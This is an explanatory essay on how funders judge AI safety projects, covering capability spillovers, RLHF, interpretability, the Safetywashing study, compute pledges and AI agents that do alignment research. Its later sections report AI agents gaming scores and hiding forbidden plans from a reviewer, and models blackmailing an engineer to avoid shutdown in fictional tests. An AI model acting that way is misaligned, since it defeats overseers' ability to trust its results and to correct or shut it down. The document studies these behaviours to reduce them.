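Funders and researchers usually have to decide about one project at a time, and past attempts to steer whole industries offer them little guidance. The decision is difficult in AI because one discovery often makes a system both safer and more capable. Suppose a team wants to build a detector for coding agents that falsely report having finished a job. A company could use it to catch dishonest agents, and also to train agents that finish more jobs.

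### A procedure for one project

To judge the project, a funder needs four estimates:

1. How much would the result add to safety if every developer used it?
2. How much would it speed up capabilities?
3. How much of each effect would have happened anyway?
4. How many developers will use the result to make their systems safer?

A project's effects on safety and capabilities are easier to compare when both are measured in days, where one day means a day's work by the whole safety field. Under the break-even rule, the project helps if it adds more days of safety work than the days by which it brings the dangerous capability forward.

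Suppose that the detector would be worth 100 days of safety work if every developer used it to monitor its agents, and that using it in training would bring the dangerous capability forward by 40 days. The developers who will monitor their agents account for 60 percent of the risk, so the safety benefit falls to 60 days. There is an even chance that companies would have found an equally good training method themselves, so the expected acceleration falls to 20 days. There is also an even chance that another team would have built the same detector just as soon, which halves both figures. The project therefore adds 30 days of safety work and brings the capability forward by 10 days, for a net gain of 20 days.

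| Change in the assumptions | Safety days gained | Days lost to faster capabilities | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 10 | +20 |
| Another team is 90 percent likely to build the detector | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Companies would never have found the training method themselves | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Developers who account for only 10 percent of the risk monitor their agents | 5 | 10 | −5 |

If another team would have done the same work, the project matters less, but it is still helpful because its effects on safety and capabilities shrink together. How developers use the detector matters more. If they use it in training but not for monitoring, the project leaves the world less prepared. Monitoring costs money and may slow an agent down, so the team might do more good by making the detector cheaper to run than by making it slightly more accurate.

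The lost days may also be worth more than the days gained. Faster capabilities remove time just before the dangerous capability arrives, when the safety field may be larger and researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous. If researchers are three times as productive by then, losing 10 days is equivalent to losing 30 days of work today, which cancels out the project's gain.

All these numbers are guesses, and a team that wants funding has a reason to guess high on safety and low on capabilities. Nielsen recommends regular independent evaluations from diverse sources. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which assumptions could reverse the answer, and an evaluator should check those first.

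### Safety that companies will pay for anyway

Companies produce some kinds of safety without help from donors or governments. Nielsen gives the example of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three crashed in the first year, and the aircraft never really recovered commercially. Other manufacturers quickly learned from the crashes to build much safer jets. Nielsen calls this feedback a safety loop. It works well when customers bear a risk that is immediate and obvious, and badly when the harm falls on other people, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure.

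Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous if it leaks, so manufacturers had a strong reason to switch to CFCs. But customers could not see that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, and it took a treaty to stop the damage.

A chatbot that ignores instructions or insults people will lose customers, so its developer will probably fix it. But if an agent sabotages its owner's security once in ten million jobs, few customers will ever notice, and a competitor gains little by advertising a lower rate. Safety researchers therefore tend to make the most difference by working on rare, severe failures, especially ones a system might hide. Research on average performance is more likely to duplicate what companies would do anyway.

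There are exceptions. Manufacturers made aircraft safer by learning from crashes, but some AI failures might be too severe to allow a second attempt. Companies may also fix a problem too late, in which case research that produces the fix sooner is still valuable.

### The dispute over training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of safety research with a large commercial use. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers use these choices to train a scoring model, then train the original model to produce answers that score highly. The method made language models much better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests, and much easier to sell.

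Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argues that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what a system does and training it on those judgements. He expected this to fail eventually, for example because people cannot judge actions whose consequences they don't understand. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in the method's deeper problems. He wanted to get a basic version working so that researchers could study those problems and build improvements, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

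Critics reply that RLHF hastened dangerous capabilities by making AI more profitable. They also worry that it hides problems, because a model trained to give answers people like may give answers that only look good. Christiano answers that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading its evaluators. He also thinks holding back useful products would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they saw what it could do.

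The commercial argument centres on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. In the comments on Christiano's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He became more willing to accept it when Habryka explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so the increase would be about 2 to 5 percent.

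Christiano then estimated that ChatGPT's release would make very advanced AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building such systems. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

If RLHF was responsible for half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks, it brought advanced AI forward by 4 to 8 weeks. To offset that, it would have to be worth at least as many weeks of safety research. Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by much less, perhaps a few days.

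They disagreed most about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought OpenAI could have built a similar product by training a model to imitate good conversations, and that someone would have developed RLHF sooner or later. Habryka thought imitation would have produced a much worse product. He cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and aggressively towards some users in February 2023, but he was relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF.

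Nielsen's safety loop supports Christiano on this point, because customers notice at once when a chatbot ignores them, so companies had a strong incentive to fix this. By the same reasoning, safety researchers can claim less credit for RLHF. If companies would have developed it a year or two later anyway, the benefit to safety is whatever researchers learned from having it early. Christiano concedes that they learned less than he had hoped. He expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He considers this the best argument that his work didn't have much impact, since researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to smaller models.

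### Interpretability and whether to publish

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. They hope, for example, to recognise a model that is planning to deceive people even when its behaviour looks harmless. But this understanding may also help people build more capable models. The 2022 paper that introduced H3, a new architecture for language models, tested its ideas on simple tasks, including one from interpretability research on how models continue a repeated pattern.

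Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers interpretability reliably beneficial. In an online discussion in early 2023, he said he could not name a leading model that owed its improved accuracy to interpretability. Paul Christiano thought the spillover from interpretability to capabilities was often well above zero, particularly for work that explains what models are doing. Both could be right, since a finding may help engineers in many small ways that nobody records. But if Christiano is right, the research most likely to reveal a model's hidden aims is also the most likely to help engineers make models more capable.

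Some researchers respond by keeping their results private. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of intelligent agents, did so partly because it thought its theoretical work might advance capabilities. But when a safety method is kept secret, other developers can't adopt it and outsiders can't find its mistakes.

Publication is a separate decision from whether to do the research. Suppose an interpretability method would have these effects, again in days:

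| Who learns of the method | Safety days gained | Days lost to faster capabilities | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the team that found it | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Safety teams at the main developers | 35 | 8 | +27 |
| Everyone | 50 | 20 | +30 |

Publishing is slightly better here than sharing the method only with safety teams. If the loss from publishing were 30 days instead of 20, restricted sharing would be better, as long as the method didn't leak. Complete secrecy is the worst choice in both cases because so few people benefit. It would be the best choice only for a method that helped capabilities much more than this one.

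### Tests for dangerous abilities

Evaluators test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as copy itself to another computer or break into a network. If they don't try hard enough to get the model to succeed, they may wrongly conclude that it can't. They therefore write careful instructions and build software that lets the model plan, remember and use tools. This work can also show other people how to get more out of the model.

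Safety testing may have sped up the development of AI agents in 2023. OpenAI's report on the safety of GPT-4 described tests by ARC Evals, a group that evaluated dangerous abilities. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* suggested that the tests may have inspired AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 pursue goals with little supervision. The commenter added that many others were already building similar tools, so the tests probably brought such agents forward by no more than a few weeks, and that the tests' benefits seemed quite strong.

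Spillover into capabilities is easier to limit for evaluations than for most research. Evaluators can publish what a model could do but share their methods only with its developer and governments. The published results might still encourage imitators, but other developers usually discover a model's abilities soon after its release.

### The Safetywashing study

A project can also look like safety research because it raises a score on a safety test, even though any gain in capabilities would have raised that score. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many common safety tests mainly measure capabilities. Its title refers to the practice of presenting improved capabilities as progress on safety.

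They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard capabilities tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that best separated the models. This combination, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. For each safety test, they ranked the models by safety score and by capabilities score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

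| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8 percent |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 percent |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 percent |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7 percent |
| Calibration error | Being as confident as accuracy justifies | 20.1 percent |
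| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to get past refusals | −31.4 percent |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 percent |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 percent |

For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so several safety tests were as closely tied to capabilities as ordinary capabilities tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that this was true of around half the safety tests they examined. QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

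Small differences between measures can change which model looks better calibrated. Suppose one model is right on 60 percent of questions and always reports 60 percent confidence, while another is right on 90 percent and always reports 90 percent. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy, so both have a calibration error of zero. The Brier score, another common measure, adds a penalty for uncertainty, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the stronger one. Lower scores are better, so the stronger model appears better calibrated when it is only more accurate. In the study, the correlation between Brier score and accuracy was 95.5 percent.

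Ren and colleagues doubt that instructions for using a test will stop people from reporting capabilities as safety. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions with clear answers to check whether models understand the text. Scores on those questions had a 76.8 percent correlation with capabilities, yet Google DeepMind had reported them as a measure of safety.

The study recommends that designers of new safety tests report how strongly scores correlate with capabilities. It also advises researchers to focus on problems that will persist as models grow. This advice is partly about counterfactual effects. If larger models avoid misconceptions anyway, a project on misconceptions adds little. Sycophancy got worse in more capable models, so researchers can't count on the next model to reduce it.

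A high correlation does not prove that capabilities cause the improvement. The companies that trained the most capable models may also have spent the most on making them behave well. Ren and colleagues partly address this by testing base models, which have not had the training that turns them into assistants. The correlation for TruthfulQA was still 69.7 percent. With only 26 models, chance could also affect the results. Even if the models had been chosen at random, a measured correlation of 40 percent, the study's cut-off for "low", would be compatible with a true value from about zero to 70 percent.

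The study also measured how tests correlate with capabilities, whereas a funder has to judge projects. A training method could improve resistance to jailbreaks, which has a low correlation with capabilities, and still contain an idea that makes all training cheaper. Conversely, a method for supervising stronger models could be valuable even though the available tests of such methods mostly measure reading and reasoning. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a test measures anything important.

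The exact percentages are out of date because the most capable models in the study, such as Llama 3 70B, are far behind those of 2026. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the tests as training methods change. The same difficulty of separating safety from capabilities came up again in 2026, in proposals to limit how much compute companies may use for capabilities.

### Small spillovers or large net benefits

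Hendrycks, who co-wrote the Safetywashing study, advises researchers to keep capability spillovers as small as possible. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of his textbook, recommends watching for unintended effects on capabilities and speeding up safety relative to capabilities. He suggests breaking broad goals into parts. For example, making a model truthful could mean making it more accurate, better at judging its own confidence, or more willing to report what it believes. Accuracy is a capability, while the other two are safety goals that researchers can work on separately.

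Christiano objected, in the same 2023 discussion, that useful safety work will often make AI more valuable too, because companies hesitate to deploy systems that make things up or fail unpredictably. Hendrycks accepted this but distinguished commercial value from general capabilities, such as reasoning and planning. A more reliable model may sell better without being any better at designing its successor. He added that the commercial effect is small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Researchers who tried to avoid every effect on investment would even have to stop discussing the dangers of AI, since that also attracts investors.

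They also disagreed about how to compare projects. Suppose two projects take the same effort, but the first produces 1 unit of safety and no capabilities, while the second produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities. Someone trying to minimise spillovers would choose the first. Christiano would subtract the harm from the benefit, which favours the second unless a unit of capabilities does more than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. His method, which the break-even rule also uses, is better for a funder who can estimate both effects. Hendrycks's advice to minimise spillovers is safer for a researcher who can't estimate them and might be tempted to exaggerate the benefit.

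Christiano guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored spillovers, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent, because they would be a minority and wouldn't be trying to advance capabilities. But a small average effect could still include a few very large spillovers. Another participant in the discussion thought some of the most valuable ideas in AI, such as RLHF, had come from people concerned about safety. Funders should therefore worry more about the rare project that removes a major obstacle to training or selling AI than about the typical interpretability paper.

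### Rules for classifying research

A government that wants to limit capabilities research can't make a separate estimate for every experiment, so it needs a general rule. The rule matters a great deal for companies that promise compute to safety in advance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that commits a fixed share of its compute before anyone knows how well safety methods will work. In the simulations, committing early has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities.

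In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose counting compute as capabilities compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the work also improves safety. Companies would use this rule when disclosing how they divide their compute. Read literally, it would classify RLHF, much of interpretability and the detector project as capabilities research, despite the detector project's net gain of 20 days.

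In practice the proposal is less strict. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition, and they describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities rather than none. They say the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use exempt compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities. But a safety team would need to know whether a project that slightly advances capabilities is exempt, and the strict and "minimal" descriptions give different answers.

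Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, explain that a strict rule can make sense because a company under a limit on capabilities work has a strong incentive to relabel that work as safety. Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI. The simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but they want to let companies use compute for safety and for serving customers. They also propose largely ignoring work that uses very little compute. This could miss a small experiment that leads to a much better training method, although using the method on a large model would still count.

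Another possible rule is to judge a project by its researchers' intentions. *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* mainly appeals to people who push the frontier forward "by your own hands and for that direct purpose". Honest researchers can easily follow this rule, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from developing RLHF for safety reasons. Ren and colleagues add that people often assume work is safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it.

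Each rule makes different mistakes:

| Rule | Work it could wrongly approve | Work it could wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by the researcher's purpose | Well-meant research with a large spillover | A small capabilities advance needed to study a danger |
| Require a safety test with a low correlation with capabilities | A method that does well on the test but also makes training cheaper | Methods for supervising stronger models |
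| Allow no positive effect on capabilities | A cheap experiment whose importance nobody recognises | The detector, RLHF and much of interpretability |
| Require a net gain under the break-even rule | A project whose backers overestimate adoption | Theory whose benefits nobody can yet estimate |

A regulator has good reason to prefer a strict rule, because companies know more than the regulator about their research and profit from describing it favourably. A donor needs a strict rule less, because she can ask for independent estimates and reject doubtful grant proposals. If she funded only projects with no effect on capabilities, she would turn down the detector, even though building it would leave the world better prepared.

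## Ways to speed up safety research, and what they have bought

A funder who has found a good safety project still has to work out what is slowing it down. The team might lack money, engineers, permission to study a company's newest model, or chips to run its experiments. AI systems can now do some of the research, which eases some of these shortages more than others.

### Money

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded the month before to study alignment. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Habryka's lower figure for worldwide AI investment in 2023, $200 billion, is more than a thousand times the size of that grant. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports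 that Coefficient also supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. University grants are much smaller. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists $300,000 to $1 million from Schmidt Sciences for ways to detect and correct deception in language models.

Governments pay for some of this work too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests powerful models before release, launched an international fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants in 2026 and a new total of £27 million. About a fifth of that is $7.5 million from OpenAI, announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

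In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to protect against biological threats. Much of AISI's work is testing, so the £120 million should not all be counted as alignment research.

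More private money may come from the AI industry's profits. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, provided both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Austin Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had done so by late November.

Chen asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Another comment was that safety money might matter less after a crash. This is plausible if capabilities also slow down, but a research team that loses its funding breaks up, and a funder can't quickly rebuild it if investment recovers. Donors who own shares in AI companies also have a financial interest in what safety researchers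 find out about those companies.

Spending measures effort but is weak evidence of results. To measure results, a funder could count how many of the projects it narrowly accepted led to a method that AI developers adopted, and do the same for those it narrowly rejected. The grants achieved little if the rejected teams did nearly as well, perhaps because somebody else funded them.

### Trained people

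In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, roughly twice his estimate for 2022. Universities and fellowship programmes train newcomers, and AI companies hire many of the best. Resolution's grant shows that money doesn't immediately solve the shortage of researchers. Only $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much compute it needs.

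More people want to do safety research than have experience in it. The 28 "experienced" safety researchers a team at Anthropic recruited for a study in 2026 had worked in the field for an average of two and a half years. New researchers need supervision, so doubling the number of trainees in one year may halve the time each one gets with a mentor.

Counting graduates would exaggerate what a training programme achieves. Some would have entered safety research anyway, and others use their skills to build more capable AI. A programme could follow its graduates for several years and compare them with applicants who just missed a place.

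### Access to frontier models

Only the companies that train frontier models can give outsiders full access to them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood. Companies have reasons to limit such access, since outsiders might leak a model or publish something embarrassing.

Safety researchers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect and modify. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety work on these models. One suggested topic is whether training can improve a model's skill at defending computer systems while barely improving its skill at attacking them.

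Results from small open models do not always carry over to large commercial ones. In April 2026, researchers working with Anthropic found a training method that did extremely well on two open-weight models, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. A university team could have found the same method and never learned that it failed at scale. Repeating more outside findings on frontier models would show how much the lack of access hinders outside research.

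### Compute and two proposed shares

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and said it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had already secured to alignment over four years. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one.

The words "to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, that would be only 1.25 percent of its stock four years later. The team apparently did not get even that much. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled for compute. *Fortune* reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never came close to supplying the promised share. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved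 its work to other groups. The pledge had included no schedule or outside check, so nobody outside the company could tell that OpenAI was falling behind on it.

Also in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and 24 other researchers proposed a larger share in *Science*, calling on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety, so this would have been a very large change. The recommendation was not binding, and no leading developer adopted it at the time. A third of a budget also differs from a third of compute, because a budget includes salaries.

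Safety projects differ greatly in how much compute they need. Some useful experiments take half an hour on a single chip, while others require training a frontier model several times. For these larger projects, safety researchers compete for chips with the company's customers and capabilities teams. A company that pledges compute to safety research could make the pledge checkable by publishing how many chip-hours each project used and its results.

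### AI systems that do safety research

AI systems now supply research labour that is cheaper than human labour. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. The weak model represents people who may have to oversee AI systems that know more than they do. Results are scored from 0, meaning the strong model ends up no better than the weak model, to 1, meaning it performs as well as it can.

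Two human researchers spent seven days improving methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a total cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on, but it did not help Claude Sonnet 4. Their second-best method made coding worse.

A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open-weight models, one kind at a time. The work went as follows:

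1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results.
3. A separate copy of Claude read the code and rejected methods that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. Each approved method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. An evaluator scored the result, and all five agents could see it before their next attempt.

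They repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model behaved honestly 40 percent of the time and training raised this to 70 percent, the method closed half the gap. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and the scores were combined with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80, 80 and 10 percent of the gap on three tests would score 40 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 57. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

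| Bad behaviour | Share of the gap that the best method closed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 96 percent |
| Deception | 82 percent |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79 percent |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67 percent |
| Social bias | 60 percent |
| Violating privacy | 57 percent |
| Seeking power | 41 percent |
| Making unsupported claims | 40 percent |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39 percent |
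| Sycophancy | 26 percent |

These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the luckiest would appear about 8 points better than it is. But luck explains only part of the improvement. On a further test that the agents never saw, the top method beat the original model for all ten behaviours, and the gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the audits by Petri, an automated tool that converses with a model and tries to provoke misconduct.

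The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents overtook the best human idea on each after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could learn from each result while the humans could not revise their ideas. The size of the lead also depends on whether the agents are compared with the average human method or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the human methods closed 20 percent of the gap on average, but the best of them came much closer to Claude's.

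The cost difference is more convincing, since Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, not counting the chips, while one researcher cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference. Most of the agents' methods were variations on published techniques, so their main advantage was the number of variations they could test.

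In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full training closed 72 percent in the released model. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it chose its examples using the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score, and because Anthropic had to train the released model for much more than these ten behaviours.

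A meaningful goal set beforehand is a better measure of what AI labour contributes than a count of experiments or agent-hours, which would exaggerate it. In February 2026 Anthropic said that by January 2027 it would build an automated system at least as good at getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as met in October, after a comparison with bounties on the biological weapons filters, though the company judged its own success.

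### Choosing which AI abilities come first

People could also speed up uses of AI other than safety research. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, a Forethought paper, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) recommend three groups of tools. The first helps people foresee problems and judge what is true, for example by forecasting. The second helps rivals reach agreements, perhaps by finding terms that two governments would both prefer to a race. The third addresses particular dangers and includes automated alignment research.

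General progress in AI will eventually make most of these tools possible, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people can speed up particular ones. Builders can collect the necessary data ahead of time, so that a tool works as soon as models are good enough. They can also design the software that will surround the model and find willing users in advance. Finally, they can persuade those who control large amounts of compute to allocate some to these tools early.

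Suppose models become good enough in 2028 to forecast political crises, and a government would normally need two years to test and adopt a forecasting tool. If it did that work beforehand with weaker models, it could use good forecasts two years sooner without anyone making models more capable. This approach also needs no agreement among rivals, whereas delaying a dangerous ability may require one.

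Forethought's 2026 note on international AI projects proposes that governments use similar methods on a larger scale. Many plans for such a project would give it a monopoly on all frontier training, but the note would limit the monopoly to very large training runs aimed at AI that can automate AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still train large models for other purposes, with inspections during training and severe penalties for cheating. Governments would reward helpful abilities with grants, prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

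Companies and countries outside the project would have less reason to resist it, because they could still profit from most kinds of AI. The note concedes that a dangerous ability might fall outside the definition, or that someone might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited work. A reader also asked how to draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. Only a handful of companies can afford such training, so inspectors could judge borderline cases individually, as courts do with fraud.

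The two proposals conflict over automated alignment research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to speed it up, but the agents in the August study designed training methods, wrote code and ran experiments, the kind of abilities the 2026 note would restrict. One way to reconcile the proposals is for the international project to develop such agents and lend them to safety researchers. Forecasting tools are less of a problem, since a model could be good at predicting elections but poor at designing its successor.

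### Whether AI labour favours safety

Companies can use the same agents to speed up capabilities research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning of "a real risk" that capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. Chen and colleagues suspect that safety will benefit less as the problems get harder. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. A failure that appears only when an agent works for several days takes far longer to study, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

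Suppose, as in the earlier example, that researchers gain 1 unit of safety knowledge a year and a dangerous capability is 8 years away. AI labour makes capabilities research four times as fast and safety research three times as fast. The capability then arrives in 2 years, with 6 units ready instead of 8, so the world is less prepared than it would have been without AI labour. But if companies were going to automate capabilities research anyway, leaving safety research unautomated would have produced only 2 units. In that case automating safety research is clearly worthwhile, even though it does not make up for the lost time. The case is weaker when safety researchers build tools that capabilities teams would otherwise have lacked.

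Safety results are also harder to check. A capabilities team can see whether a model solves more problems, but a safety team may have no test for whether a model would act against its operators in an untested situation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and chose behaviours that existing tests could measure. They cite Aleksandr Bowkis and others, who argue that automated research is dangerous where people must judge the results themselves, because they may miss the agents' mistakes. The title of their blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, limits the claim to failures that are already well understood.

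Some agents cheated even on tasks with clear scores. In April, an agent that was supposed to learn from a weak teacher on mathematics problems skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer. In August, Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods they reported came from the detected cheating. They point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that would try harder.

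Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong supervision will eventually let people train agents to judge research that has no clear score. Resolution argues in its founding announcement that theory allows more automation, because a principled approach gives researchers better ways to filter ideas. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof of any length, although someone must still decide whether the theorem describes a real AI system. Neither approach has yet produced a reliable way to check the hardest safety research. For now, AI labour speeds up the measurable part of the field most, and companies already have the strongest reason to fund that part themselves.

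### What the extra effort has achieved

Some safety research has produced large improvements with fairly few resources. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated which training prevents this. They mainly measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained the model on different sets of data and measured the amount in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

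| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 percent |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15 percent |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3 percent |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1 percent |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1 percent |

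The last result is the most useful because what the model learned carried over to a different situation. It was trained on ordinary conversations in which it advised a user facing a dilemma, whereas in the tests the AI had to act by itself. The training also used only about one twenty-eighth as much data as the larger set of examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 percent. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, cutting the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment.

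Training models on situations like those in the tests produced good scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from the tests. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem solved. Automated researchers pose the same danger because they improve whatever score they are given. Chen and colleagues found that results from working on a single test did not generalise, so they used several tests and kept another hidden.

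These experiments involved older models and behaviours that researchers already knew about. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considered most models at the time fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. His colleague Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

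For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain fully how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts, but Lindsey's update also reports that this has proved difficult. On December 3, 2026, the team announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and others, describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Both teams decided that the original goal was too distant to be their main priority.

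The earlier research still produced useful tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these tools on its deployed models, and the team uses interpretability to investigate why a model misbehaved. This is less than the team set out to achieve, but it may be more useful to someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years.

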